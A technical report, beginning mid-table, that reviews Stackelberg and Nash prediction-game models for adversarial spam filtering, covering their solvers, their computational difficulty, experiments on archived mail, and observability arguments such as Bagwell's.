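| **256** | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| **1,024** | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The number of changes falls as $\rho_D$ rises, but much more slowly than the inverse proportionality the paper describes. From the first row to the last, $\rho_D$ rises 256-fold, while the additions per spam message fall about 18-fold. One likely reason is that when $\rho_D$ is small, senders stop changing their mail once it is safely past the filter. The learner also chooses a different $w$ for each $\rho_D$, which affects how much senders change their mail.

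As $\rho_D$ goes to infinity, the steps shrink to zero under all three losses, and the learner's problem reduces to ordinary training. This gives a standard SVM if the learner uses the hinge loss and logistic regression if it uses the logistic loss.

### Honest and abusive senders as one player

All three instances still assume that one player writes all the mail. Since the data generator treats each message separately, $n$ senders with one message each would respond exactly as the single player does. Brückner uses this fact in the simultaneous game, replacing the data generator with $n$ players to prove that the equilibrium is unique. The equivalence would fail if spammers competed, because one sender's loss would then depend on what the others write.

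The modeller can still treat senders differently after merging them. The response depends on $c_{D,i}$ and $\rho_D$ only through their ratio, so a small factor $c_{D,i}$ has the same effect as a heavy penalty for changing the data. The modeller could give a small factor to a bank whose lawyers approve every notice, and a larger one to a newsletter publisher who watches his wording to get past filters. Brückner and Scheffer had no information about individual senders and set all the factors equal in their experiments.

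Equal factors probably understate how much a large spammer will change his messages. He writes one template, and a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sends thousands of messages based on it. He rewrites the template once and benefits in every copy, but the model counts the effort of rewriting separately for each copy. A modeller who can recognise copies of the same template could allow for this by giving them larger factors.

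## Computing the equilibrium

After writing down both players' objectives, the modeller still has to find the learner's best weights. Calculus was enough for one message with one feature, but thousands of words require a solver. Whether the solver finds the best weights or only acceptable ones depends largely on the loss functions.

### Why two levels are hard

One-level problems with linear objectives and constraints are easy to solve, even with millions of unknowns. Adding a second level makes them NP-hard, a result that Brückner and Scheffer take from a 1985 paper by Jeroslow. To see why, suppose the leader chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest $y$ with $y \le x$ and $y \le 1 - x$. The follower then picks the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$, which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. A leader who wants $y$ to be zero must therefore choose one of those two values,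 although its own constraints allow every number in between.

With many such pairs, the leader faces many yes-or-no choices. Suppose its numbers must also satisfy $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_kx_k = T$. To bring every $y$ to zero, the leader must then find a set of the $a_i$ that adds up to exactly $T$, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every long list of large numbers.

The follower's constraints cause the difficulty, because its response switches from one constraint to the other at $x = \tfrac12$. The 2011 theorem avoids such switches by assuming that senders can choose any features. More general methods keep the constraints and replace the follower's problem with its optimality conditions, but Brückner and Scheffer note that these methods suit only small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

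### What the 2011 method finds

The single-level problem is smooth if the losses are, but it is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer propose solving it with sequential quadratic programming. Each step approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones near the current point, then uses the solution of this easier problem to choose the next point. They prove that the method can find a point satisfying the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the rule "the slope is zero" to problems with constraints. This requires the learner's loss to have two continuous derivatives and the data generator's convex loss to have three.

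Satisfying the KKT conditions doesn't guarantee a local minimum, because a local maximum can satisfy them too. Brückner and Scheffer present their result as a way to find a local optimum, but they don't prove that it finds one, and they don't claim a global optimum. A modeller can start the solver from several points and keep the best solution, but won't know whether a better one exists.

Size is less of a problem because each filter was trained on only 400 messages, even though the mail collections had between about 215,000 and 582,000 features. The kernel version writes the weights as a combination of the training messages, $w = \sum_j \beta_j\phi(x_j)$, so the solver only has to find 400 numbers $\beta_j$ and 400 step sizes. In ordinary training, this restriction doesn't exclude the optimal $w$, since any component orthogonal to every $\phi(x_j)$ adds to the penalty without changing the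 messages' scores.

In the game, that part also lengthens the senders' steps, so the restriction can exclude the optimum. A simple example has two legitimate messages that use a single feature, equal to 1 in one and $-1$ in the other, and senders with the linear loss. If the learner puts weight on a second feature, which neither message uses, both senders lower their scores by pushing that feature below zero, and this can lower the learner's cost. No real sender could push an unused feature below zero, so the restriction probably benefits a provider.

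Brückner and Scheffer timed their methods on 50 to 3,200 emails. Solving the games took considerably longer than ordinary training, and the gap grew with the number of emails. The game with the linear loss, which needs no numerical search for the step sizes, was the fastest to solve.

### Squared losses

One version of the game has a global solution that a computer can find quickly. Each example has a feature vector $x_i$, a true label $y_i$ and a target $t_i$, the prediction that the data provider would like to get. A wine producer, for instance, may want a score of at least 8 for a wine that deserves 5. The provider and the learner minimise

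$$(w^\top x_i' - t_i)^2 + \gamma\|x_i' - x_i\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i (w^\top x_i' - y_i)^2.$$

The provider again moves each example along $w$, but now the size of the step has a formula. After the response, the prediction is

$$\frac{w^\top x_i + \alpha t_i}{1 + \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma},$$

a weighted average of the original prediction and the target. Larger weights shift it towards the target, because a small change in the features then goes a long way.

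Squared losses describe some providers' goals better than others'. In this model, a producer whose wine already scores above the target would pay to lower the score. It also matters that the learner has no penalty on its weights here.

Take two examples with a single feature, equal to 2 and 1. Their true labels are 1 and 0, the provider wants a prediction of 0 for both, and $\gamma = 1$. The learner's loss after the response is

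$$\left(\frac{2w}{1+w^2} - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{w}{1+w^2}\right)^2.$$

| Weight $w$ | Predictions after the response | Learner's loss | Provider's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.69 and 0.34 | 0.215 | 0.69 |
| **0.5** | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| **2** | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |

A learner that ignores the data provider's response chooses a weight of 0.4. It expects predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 and a loss of 0.2, but its actual loss is about 0.215. A learner that leads raises the weight to 0.5 and gets the predictions that the first learner expected. A weight of 2 gives the same predictions, but it provokes far more manipulation and makes the provider's loss four times as large. The learner's loss is the same at both weights, though even a small penalty on the weight would make 0.5 the better choice.

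The loss also satisfies the first-order conditions at $w = 1$, which is a local maximum. A solver is unlikely to stop there, but it can easily stop at the wrong minimum. If the provider's target for the first example is 0.1 instead of 0, the two minima are no longer equally good, with a loss of about 0.192 at $w = 0.49$ and 0.168 at $w = 2.33$. A solver that starts from the ordinary training solution, $w = 0.4$, and goes downhill in small steps ends at $w = 0.49$.

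### One convex problem instead of thirty

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding found the first global method for this game in 2020. According to *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the method starts with a guess $q$ for the lowest possible loss and checks whether any weights give a lower loss. If some do, the next guess is lower, and otherwise it is higher, so each check halves the remaining range.

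The check is a nonconvex problem, but its only constraint is the quadratic equation linking $\alpha$ to $w$, so the S-lemma can convert it into an equivalent convex problem. This is a semidefinite program (SDP), in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The method had to solve about 30 SDPs for each test problem. Its convergence proof also assumes exact solutions, but solvers return only approximate ones.

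Wang and colleagues made $q$ one of the unknowns, so that a single SDP finds the largest value that no weights can beat. A change of coordinates then splits the condition on the matrix into many smaller conditions, which gives a second-order cone program (SOCP). The SOCP is much faster to solve, but setting it up requires the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with one more row than there are features.

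On artificial data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the original method took just over two hours, the single SDP about three minutes, and the SOCP 0.37 seconds. The paper's claimed speed-up of more than 20,000 times compares the SOCP with the original method, but leaves out the 0.41 seconds spent computing eigenvalues. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times. The omission matters more for larger problems. With 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the SOCP took 2.6 seconds and the eigenvalue computation 10.4 seconds, though the total was still far less than the SDP's time of well over two hours.

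### Moving the problem onto a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, got rid of the eigenvalue computation with a change of variables:

$$\tilde w = \frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

The new variables always satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2 + \tilde\alpha^2 = 1$, so they lie on a sphere. Geometrically this is a stereographic projection, which mapmakers use in the other direction to flatten a globe. The fraction disappears from the loss, which becomes an ordinary sum of squares:

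$$\Big\|\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}\,t + \frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w - \Big(y - \frac{t}{2}\Big)\Big\|^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the examples, and $t$ and $y$ list their targets and labels.

With the original targets of 0, the example turns into a problem on the unit circle. The weight 0.5 becomes the point $(0.8, -0.6)$ and the weight 2 becomes $(0.8, 0.6)$. The loss is now $(\tilde w - 1)^2 + (\tilde w/2)^2$, which depends only on the first coordinate, so the two points have the same loss.

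The top of the circle, $(0, 1)$, corresponds to an infinitely large weight. Wang and colleagues assume that the original problem has an optimum so that they can translate the solution back. This assumption fails, for example, if the provider's targets are the true labels and no linear model fits the data exactly. As the learner increases its weights, the provider brings the predictions closer to the true labels, and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. A penalty on the weights would prevent this, but it would also change the problem on the sphere.

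The sphere isn't a convex set, so a solver could still stop at the wrong point, but there is now a test for the right one. If $r$ is the point on the sphere and the loss is $r^\top H r + 2g^\top r$ plus a constant, then $r$ is a global minimum exactly when some number $\lambda$ satisfies

$$(H + \lambda I)\,r = -g \quad\text{and}\quad H + \lambda I \text{ has no negative eigenvalues.}$$

The equation alone guarantees only that the slope along the sphere is zero. The weight 1 in the example satisfies the equation with $\lambda = -\tfrac14$ but fails the condition on the eigenvalues.

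Wang and colleagues tried two existing solvers on the new problem. The first, LTRSR, builds up its solution from products of the data matrix with vectors, so it can skip every zero in the data. The second is a Newton method adapted to the sphere, which they note is not guaranteed to find the global minimum. On artificial data with 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and 0.1% of entries non-zero, the SOCP took 18 minutes, the Newton method 12 seconds and LTRSR 0.24 seconds. On real data about wines and house prices, the losses differed from the SOCP's by at most 0.0034%.

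Zeros are common in spam filtering. An email with 200 different words from a dictionary of 500,000 has 0.04% non-zero entries.

### The 2026 solver

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, from April 2026, solves the problem on the sphere with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The method keeps two copies of the unknown point. Each round moves the first copy to reduce the loss while keeping it near the second, puts the second copy back on the sphere, and updates a correction that pulls the two together. Moving the first copy requires solving a linear system with the same matrix every round, so a faster variant factorises the matrix once and reuses the factors.

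The paper reports these times in seconds for 15,000 examples and 30,000 features:

| Non-zero entries | SOCP | LTRSR | Faster ADMM variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 516.4 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
| **0.1%** | 466.9 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| **0.01%** | 342.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

ADMM is faster than LTRSR only on the sparsest data, and even there it is slower if the examples far outnumber the features. With 90,000 examples, ADMM took 9.0 seconds and LTRSR took 2.8. The comparison may also understate LTRSR's speed. For data of the same size with 1% non-zero entries, the 2022 paper reported 1,539 seconds for the SOCP and 2.4 for LTRSR. On the newer computer, the SOCP took a third of the time but LTRSR took nearly three times as long, so LTRSR may have been poorly set up for that machine.

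The guarantee of global optimality in the title doesn't hold as stated. The paper shows that the method converges to points satisfying the KKT conditions and argues that any such point on a sphere is a global optimum, but this argument omits the eigenvalue condition. In the example with a target of 0.1, the method converges to the worse minimum at 0.49 when it starts from $w = 0.5$ with the penalty parameter set to 5 and no initial correction. In the paper's tests on real data, the method's losses were within 0.01% of the SOCP's, so the error may seldom matter in practice. A user can check the eigenvalue condition after the solver has finished.

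The paper's description of the game also differs from its equations. In the text, the learner keeps retraining on the altered data until the interaction reaches an equilibrium. In the equations, the learner anticipates the data generator's response and commits once. In the same example, retraining from $w = 0.4$ would settle near 0.49, whereas the best single commitment is 2.33.

### Gradient methods for other costs

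The sphere works only for squared losses and linear predictors. For other smooth costs, *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) simulates the follower. The simulated follower starts from some action and takes $T$ small steps, each in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Each step depends smoothly on the leader's action, so the algorithm can compute how a small change in that action would affect the follower's final action and, through it, the leader's payoff. The leader then takes its own step, and the process repeats.

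The derivatives can be calculated backward or forward. The backward method stores all $T$ steps and works through them in reverse. The forward method updates the derivatives as it goes and stores only the latest step. In one test, the backward method's running time hardly changed as the number of variables grew, while the forward method's grew in proportion to that number. A modeller would normally use the backward method unless memory runs out.

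Both methods require the follower to have a unique best response and a known payoff function. They also follow the slope of the leader's payoff, so they can stop at a local optimum, as the 2011 method can.

### When the follower's cost is unknown

An email provider rarely knows a spammer's cost of rewriting a message, but it can change its filter and observe how the spam changes. In the earlier example with one spam message, the sender responded to a weight $w$ with the feature $6 - w$, and the learner's cost was $-wx' + \tfrac12w^2$. Suppose the learner knows only its own cost and starts at the simultaneous game's weight of 3, where it observes $x' = 3$ and a cost of $-4.5$. It then tries 2.9, waits for the sender to adapt, and observes $x' = 3.1$ and a cost of $-4.785$. The lower weight reduced its cost, so the learner continues towards the leader's weight of 2 without ever learning the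 sender's cost. If it had evaluated the change on the mail it already had, with $x'$ fixed at 3, it would have found a slope of zero and kept the weight at 3.

*Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (Li and Han, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm that doesn't need exact best responses. The leader tries its current action and several nearby ones, and each observed response must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best response. The trials can't be too close together, because that magnifies the errors in the responses, or too far apart, because they then miss the curvature between them. The algorithm converges quickly to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on $\varepsilon$. The proof requires the leader's cost, with the follower's response included, to be strongly convex, which rules out the two-minimum example above.

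The number of trials is a practical obstacle. In one scheme Li and Han analyse, the leader raises and lowers each of its $n$ variables in turn, so a filter with 10,000 weights needs 20,001 trials for a single step.

*Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games* (Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only two trials per round, one with the leader's current action and one with that action shifted in a random direction. It allows several followers, who adapt for a limited number of steps before the leader looks at the result. If the followers get close enough to equilibrium each time, the leader approaches a point where the slope of its cost function is zero. Under a further condition, it approaches a local Stackelberg equilibrium. Using fewer trials per round makes the estimate of the slope noisier. The paper's bound on the squared slope is proportional to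 the number of variables and falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The method was tested by simulating road tolls in Sioux Falls, where the planner could see the traffic on each road but not where drivers wanted to go. A planner can measure congestion directly, whereas an email provider can compute its loss only if it knows which of the new messages are spam. The provider also has to leave each trial filter running until senders have adapted, and its customers receive whatever gets through in the meantime. Both papers also assume that the follower's response changes smoothly with the leader's action, which isn't true of a sender who can only keep or delete a word.

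## Testing the model on later data

The theory doesn't rule out that a solver finds good weights for a game that describes real senders badly. As Hardt and colleagues point out, Brückner and Scheffer define their equilibrium on the training sample. Hardt and colleagues define theirs on the underlying distribution, so they also have to prove that what holds for a sample carries over to new data. Only experiments can show how well the Stackelberg filters do on later mail.

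### Four collections of old mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters in 2011 on four collections:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| **Mailing lists** | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| **Private** | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| **TREC 2007** | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

The second collection combines messages from public mailing lists with spam from a spam trap, an address set up to attract spam. The third contains newsletters and the researchers' own mail, and the fourth is a public test collection.

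The researchers sorted each collection by date and kept the 4,000 oldest emails for training. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from these, trained every filter on them, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and measured how well each filter did on each block. They did not retrain the filters between blocks, so by the last block of the mailing-list collection, the filters were classifying mail about seven years newer than their training data.

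Their measure was the F-measure. If a filter catches $c$ spam messages, misses $m$ and blocks $b$ legitimate ones, it is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + m + b}.$$

A blocked invoice therefore counts the same as a delivered advertisement, although a provider would consider the blocked invoice much worse. High scores can also be misleading. According to Brückner, 65% to 77% of the emails in these collections were spam, so a filter that blocked everything would score between about 0.79 and 0.87.

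For each block, Brückner and Scheffer compared every pair of methods using a paired t-test on the 20 pairs of scores. If the difference was significant at the 5% level, they counted a win for the method with the higher F-measure. Each of the four collections had 20 blocks, so they compared each pair of methods 80 times.

### Nash against Stackelberg

The three Stackelberg filters differ in the loss they assume for senders. Brückner and Scheffer compared them with a plain SVM, logistic regression, the SVM for invariances and Nash logistic regression. They had introduced the last of these, a filter for simultaneous play, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). The table gives each method's significant wins and losses, with totals over all six opponents.

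| Method | Against plain SVM | Against logistic regression | Against Nash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash logistic regression** | 72–0 | 72–0 | – | 288–41 |
| **Stackelberg, logistic loss** | 69–6 | 57–5 | 16–14 | 243–62 |
| **Stackelberg, linear loss** | 54–6 | 48–6 | 17–33 | 198–105 |
| **SVM for invariances** | 64–2 | 41–3 | 6–40 | 188–108 |
| **Stackelberg, worst-case loss** | 50–8 | 29–0 | 2–57 | 117–198 |
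| **Logistic regression** | 44–6 | – | 0–72 | 58–253 |
| **Plain SVM** | – | 6–44 | 0–72 | 28–353 |

As Brückner and Scheffer conclude, the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss has more wins than losses against every other method. But it leads the Nash filter by only two wins, and the Nash filter has the better total because it beat the weaker methods more consistently.

Only the comparison between these two filters bears on the order of play. In the later definition by Brückner and colleagues, Nash logistic regression gives both players the same losses and penalties as the Stackelberg game with logistic loss, so the two games differ only in whether the data generator sees the model before acting. If the filters were equally good on every block, about 4 of the 80 tests would be significant by chance. Instead, 30 were, so the filters differ, though which one is better depends on the collection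 and the period. The experiment is good evidence for modelling the opponent, but it doesn't show that leading is better than simultaneous play.

These results also don't show whether worst-case models are too pessimistic for spam. The Stackelberg filter with worst-case loss did badly against the other game models. But the SVM for invariances, which is also designed for the worst case, did almost as well as the linear-loss filter, with 20 wins and 23 losses against it.

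The win counts don't show how large the differences were, and the tests are not fully independent. Each set of 20 filters was trained on overlapping samples of the same 4,000 emails, and all of them were tested on the same later mail. A significant result means that the difference would probably hold if the filters were trained on another sample of the old mail. There are only four collections from which to judge whether it would also hold for another provider's mail.

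On the TREC 2007 collection, most methods did about equally well, though the Nash filter and the Stackelberg filters with logistic and linear loss did slightly better. Brückner and Scheffer believe that the game models had little room to improve on the others because the mail hardly changed over such a short period. This is plausible, but the other three collections differ from this one in more than the length of time they cover.

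### How much depends on tuning

In his thesis, Brückner reports the Stackelberg experiment again without the Nash filter. The results among the three Stackelberg filters are the same as in 2011, but the plain SVM now beats logistic regression by 40 to 2, whereas logistic regression had won by 44 to 6. Since the data are the same, different tuning could explain the reversal. The thesis also uses a different version of the SVM for invariances, in which the adversary removes features instead of scaling them, and it now loses to the linear-loss filter by 5 to 40.

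The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss still easily beats both ordinary methods, the SVM by 63 to 5 and logistic regression by 68 to 5, so its advantage over ordinary training seems fairly robust. Its lead of 16 to 14 over the Nash filter does not seem robust, given that the ranking of two standard methods can reverse so completely.

The thesis allows an indirect comparison with simultaneous play. Its chapter on Nash games reports the same results when the plain SVM, logistic regression and the SVM for invariances are compared with one another, so the runs are probably the same. Against these three methods combined, the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss has 187 wins and 11 losses, Nash logistic regression has 173 wins and 18 losses, and a Nash version of the SVM has 193 wins and 7 losses. The Stackelberg filter again does about as well as the Nash filters.

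The hardest setting to tune is $\rho_D$, the size of the penalty on senders for changing their mail. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tuned the penalties by cross-validation within the 400 training messages. Those messages all came from the oldest mail, so they contain little information about how senders will later change their mail.

A year later, Brückner and colleagues tried tuning on slightly newer mail. They trained Nash filters on messages from the oldest 2,000 emails and compared settings on messages from the next 2,000. The value this gave for the learner's own penalty was close to the best value for the later mail in all four collections. But $\rho_D$, the penalty for changing the data, made almost no difference to the F-measure on the newer messages. They concluded that $\rho_D$ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the later period or some other knowledge of the senders,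 and they fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM. The 2011 filters were tuned by cross-validation on even older mail, which is unlikely to have worked better, so their values of $\rho_D$ may have been partly arbitrary.

The Nash SVM needs a smooth loss in place of the hinge loss, so the 2012 paper also tests whether this change alone explains the improvement. An SVM with the same smooth loss and no opponent lost to the plain SVM by 0 to 53 and to the Nash SVM by 2 to 74, so the improvement must come from adding the data generator.

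### More old mail, smaller gains

Adding the data generator could help even if it doesn't predict what real senders do. In the small examples solved by hand, the game acted partly like a stronger penalty on the weights, which helps most when there are few training messages.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 50 to 3,200 of the provider's emails. Except for the worst-case version, the game models did significantly better than ordinary training, but their advantage shrank as the sample grew. Some of the advantage probably came from coping better with small samples. If it all came from anticipating spammers' responses to a new filter, there would be less reason for it to shrink, because old mail can't contain those responses. A larger sample may also have reduced the advantage by including more of the tricks that spammers use again later.

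The extra computing time, by contrast, grew with the sample. Brückner and colleagues couldn't say which of two solvers was better for their Nash filters, because each was faster in some cases, but one took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. A provider with thousands of labelled messages might therefore wait much longer for a rather small improvement.

The computed word changes don't show where the advantage comes from either. The data generator mostly left legitimate mail unchanged in 2011, which is reassuring, but the model itself produced those responses. In the 2012 paper, with $\rho_D$ fixed at 8, the number of words added to spam ranged from 8.6 for the mailing lists to 24.3 for the private collection. In his thesis, Brückner attributes these differences to the learner's penalty, whose value varied between the collections.

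Neither experiment compared the added words with the words that became more common in later spam. This comparison would be easy, since it needs only the archives and the altered samples. If the model added "meeting" and "invoice" to spam in 2007 and spammers were using those words more by 2009, that would be some evidence that it correctly predicted the direction of change.

### An opponent who follows the model

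Brückner and colleagues also tested their filters against a simulated opponent. The learner drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the old mail and trained a Nash filter and an ordinary one. The data generator drew a separate sample of the same size and altered it according to the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then scored both filters on the altered and unaltered versions of this sample, and repeated the procedure 100 times for each collection.

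The table gives the average F-measures for logistic regression and its Nash version. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows how often senders would have to alter their mail for the Nash filter to have the higher F-measure on average.

| Collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary, Nash | Altered mail: ordinary, Nash | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 0.957, 0.924 | 0.912, 0.925 | 72% |
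| **Private** | 0.961, 0.944 | 0.903, 0.912 | 65% |
| **Mailing lists** | 0.987, 0.984 | 0.958, 0.976 | 14% |
| **TREC 2007** | 0.980, 0.979 | 0.955, 0.961 | 14% |

As expected, the Nash filter did better on altered mail in every collection. On the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 when senders altered their messages and lost 0.033 when they didn't, so it would be worth using only if they altered them most of the time. On the mailing lists, it lost almost nothing on unaltered mail. The break-even point for TREC 2007 is rough because it depends on a difference of 0.001. The Nash SVM lost less on unaltered mail. On the provider's collection, it scored 0.939 on both altered and unaltered mail, while the plain SVM scored 0.955 on unaltered mail and 0.928 on altered mail.

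This opponent works out its messages from its own sample, without seeing the filter, and sends the same ones whichever filter the learner has deployed. Logistic regression therefore scored 0.912 on the provider's mail against an opponent who expected the Nash filter. A spammer who had studied the logistic regression filter could have targeted its weights, and the score might have been lower.

In the test, the opponent alters its mail by the same rules that the learner assumed in training, so the test measures how the filter performs when those rules are right, but not how often they are right.

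### Archived senders never saw the filter

The spammers in the four collections were real, but none of them had seen the filters in the experiment. They wrote to get past the filters in use at the time, and they also moved on to new products and campaigns. The archives mix both kinds of change, so a filter that does well on them has proved robust to drift, and perhaps to the way spammers respond to filters in general.

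Filters trained on similar mail tend to give high weights to the same words, so a spammer who drops "lottery" to get past one filter is more likely to get past the others too. But nobody can tell from the archives how much of the change in spam came from spammers adapting to filters in this way.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with texts whose writers have no reason to evade a classifier, such as news reports sorted by topic. If the game models also beat ordinary training on later news, their success with spam would be weaker evidence that they had anticipated the spammers.

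Archived mail has a deeper problem as a test of leading. It is the same for every filter, whereas a leader's advantage comes from the effect of its filter on the mail. The earlier example with one spam message and one feature makes this easy to calculate. The learner's cost was $-wx' + \tfrac12w^2$, and the sender's response to a weight $w$ was $x' = 6 - w$. Suppose we test the three weights from that example on two archives, one of unaltered mail and one that senders wrote in response to the leader's filter, and then let the sender respond to each weight in turn:

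| Learner | Cost on unaltered mail, $x' = 6$ | Cost on mail written for the leader's filter, $x' = 4$ | Cost after the response to its own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the response, $w = 6$** | −18 | −6 | 18 |
| **Simultaneous play, $w = 3$** | −13.5 | −7.5 | −4.5 |
| **Leads, $w = 2$** | −10 | −6 | −6 |

On unaltered mail, the weight that ignores the senders' response gives the best results of the three, and the leader's weight gives the worst. The Nash weight does better than the leader's even on mail that senders wrote for the leader's filter. The leader's weight does best only in the last column, which shows how each filter performs on the mail that senders write in response to it.

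This happens because the best filter for a fixed archive is the best response to that archive, and a leader gives up its best response in order to influence the sender. An archive may still favour the leader's filter for another reason, such as better protection against drift. But the near-draw between the Nash and Stackelberg filters doesn't count for or against leading, because the experiment left out the leader's influence on the sender, which is supposed to make leading worthwhile.

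### Letting the opponent see the filter

A proper test must give each filter its own later mail, written by senders who have been able to study that filter. Benfield and colleagues include this step in training, where their adversary generates new data while observing the classifier. The test must repeat the step after training, with an opponent that doesn't come from the learner's own model.

An email provider could try this with real spammers. It would deploy one filter, give senders time to probe it and adapt, label a random sample of the mail that arrives, and then repeat the process with the next filter. Running all the filters at once on different customers would be quicker, but a spammer who sends one template to everybody would adapt to the mixture of filters rather than to any one of them.

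To find out whether it benefits from leading, the provider would need to test at least an ordinary filter, a Nash filter and a Stackelberg filter with the same assumed costs, each once where senders can inspect it and once where they can't. If the assumed costs are right, the Stackelberg filter should do at least as well as the Nash filter when both are visible, and it may do worse when both are hidden. Repeating the conditions in a random order would help separate the effect of visibility from drift. The provider should also measure the loss it cares about, since a filter can have a good F-measure and still block too many invoices.

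Such a trial would be slow and hard on customers. It would be easier to pay people to rewrite real spam until it passes a filter, with a limited number of attempts. They would have to keep the message persuasive, so they couldn't use the fractional words and impossible feature vectors that the theory allows. Their edits would also help estimate the data generator's cost function without relying on old mail. A program could replace these people, but its cost function should differ from the one the learner assumed, because otherwise the test would mostly check whether the solver worked.

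In 2019, Naveiro and Ríos Insua simulated an attacker who does see the model. They used data on 4,898 white wines, each with eleven measurements and a quality score from 0 to 10. The learner trained a linear model on two thirds of the wines. A rival producer then saw the weights and altered the measurements of the remaining third, trying to push every predicted score towards 0 while keeping the changes small.

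The experiment compared ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights, with a Stackelberg learner, which anticipates how the data generator will respond to its model. When the generator cared little about the predictions, it left the data almost unchanged and the two models did equally well. As it cared more, the error of ridge regression rose, while the Stackelberg learner's error stayed almost constant. Training the Stackelberg learner took a little over two minutes on a laptop processor.

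Naveiro and Ríos Insua call the successful learner "Nash", but it commits first and the attacker responds, so in this report's terms it is a Stackelberg leader. They didn't include a model for simultaneous play, so the result supports anticipating an informed attacker over ignoring him, but doesn't show whether a Nash model would have done as well. They also gave the learner the exact weights the attacker put on the predictions and the changes, which an email provider would have to guess.

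## When the data generator sees little, or its costs are misjudged

A provider that wants to lead has to guess how much of its filter senders will see and how much they mind changing their mail. If it guesses either wrong, it can lose more than it expected to gain by leading.

### The price of guessing wrong

In the example with one spam message, the learner's cost was $-wx' + \tfrac12w^2$ and the sender's response was $x' = 6 - w$. The learner chose a weight of 6 when it ignored the response, 3 when both players moved simultaneously, and 2 when it moved first. The table gives the learner's cost in three situations. In the middle one, the sender can't see the filter and sends his Nash message, $x' = 3$.

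| Learner's weight | Sender changes nothing | Sender responds without seeing the filter | Sender sees the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | −18 | 0 | 18 |
| **3** | −13.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| **2** | −10 | −4 | −6 |

With the Nash weight, the learner's cost is at most −4.5 in all three situations, and every other weight has a higher worst-case cost. The Nash weight also happens to be the best choice for a learner that thinks the three situations are equally likely. Its average cost is −7.5, compared with −6.67 for a weight of 2 and 0 for a weight of 6.

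Now suppose the learner is sure that the sender will respond, and thinks he will see the filter with probability $p$. The leader's weight then has an expected cost of $-4 - 2p$, which beats the Nash weight once $p$ exceeds $\tfrac14$. But the learner can also pick a weight in between. If a sender who can't see the filter sends $x_0$, the learner's expected cost is

$$-w\big(p(6 - w) + (1-p)x_0\big) + \tfrac12w^2.$$

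Setting the slope to zero gives $(1 + 2p)\,w = 6p + (1-p)x_0$. In equilibrium the sender who can't see the filter guesses the weight correctly, so $x_0 = 6 - w$ and

$$w = \frac{6}{2 + p}.$$

The weight falls smoothly from 3 to 2 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. At $p = \tfrac12$ the weight is 2.4 and the learner's cost is −5.76, most of the way from −4.5 to −6. Even at $p = 0.1$, the learner gets about a quarter of the gain from leading. So a learner whose filter is only occasionally seen still gets some of the benefit of leading, as long as the sender who does see the filter knows what he has seen.

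### Bagwell's objection

The case is different when the sender always sees the filter, but slightly unreliably. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

The game with the strict and lenient filters illustrates his argument. The leader chose the lenient filter, for a loss of 2 instead of 4, because the sender rewrites his template against the strict one. Suppose the sender tests the filter before he acts, and the test is wrong 1% of the time.

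The lenient filter can't be part of an equilibrium in which both players choose definite actions. If it were, the sender would know before testing that the filter was lenient, so he would put a "strict" result down to the 1% error and keep his template. The learner could then install the strict filter without the sender reacting, and its cost would drop to 1. The only equilibrium in definite actions is the strict filter with the rewritten template, the same as if the sender couldn't see the filter at all. This holds for any error rate above zero, even one in a billion.

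Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the filter game with 1% noise, it works as follows:

1. The learner installs the lenient filter with probability 0.99 and the strict one with probability 0.01.
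2. After the result "lenient", the sender keeps his template. After the result "strict", he has either tested a strict filter correctly ($0.01 \times 0.99$) or a lenient one wrongly ($0.99 \times 0.01$). These are equally likely, so he is indifferent, and he rewrites with probability 0.34.
3. Given those responses, either filter costs the learner 2.01, so it is willing to randomise.

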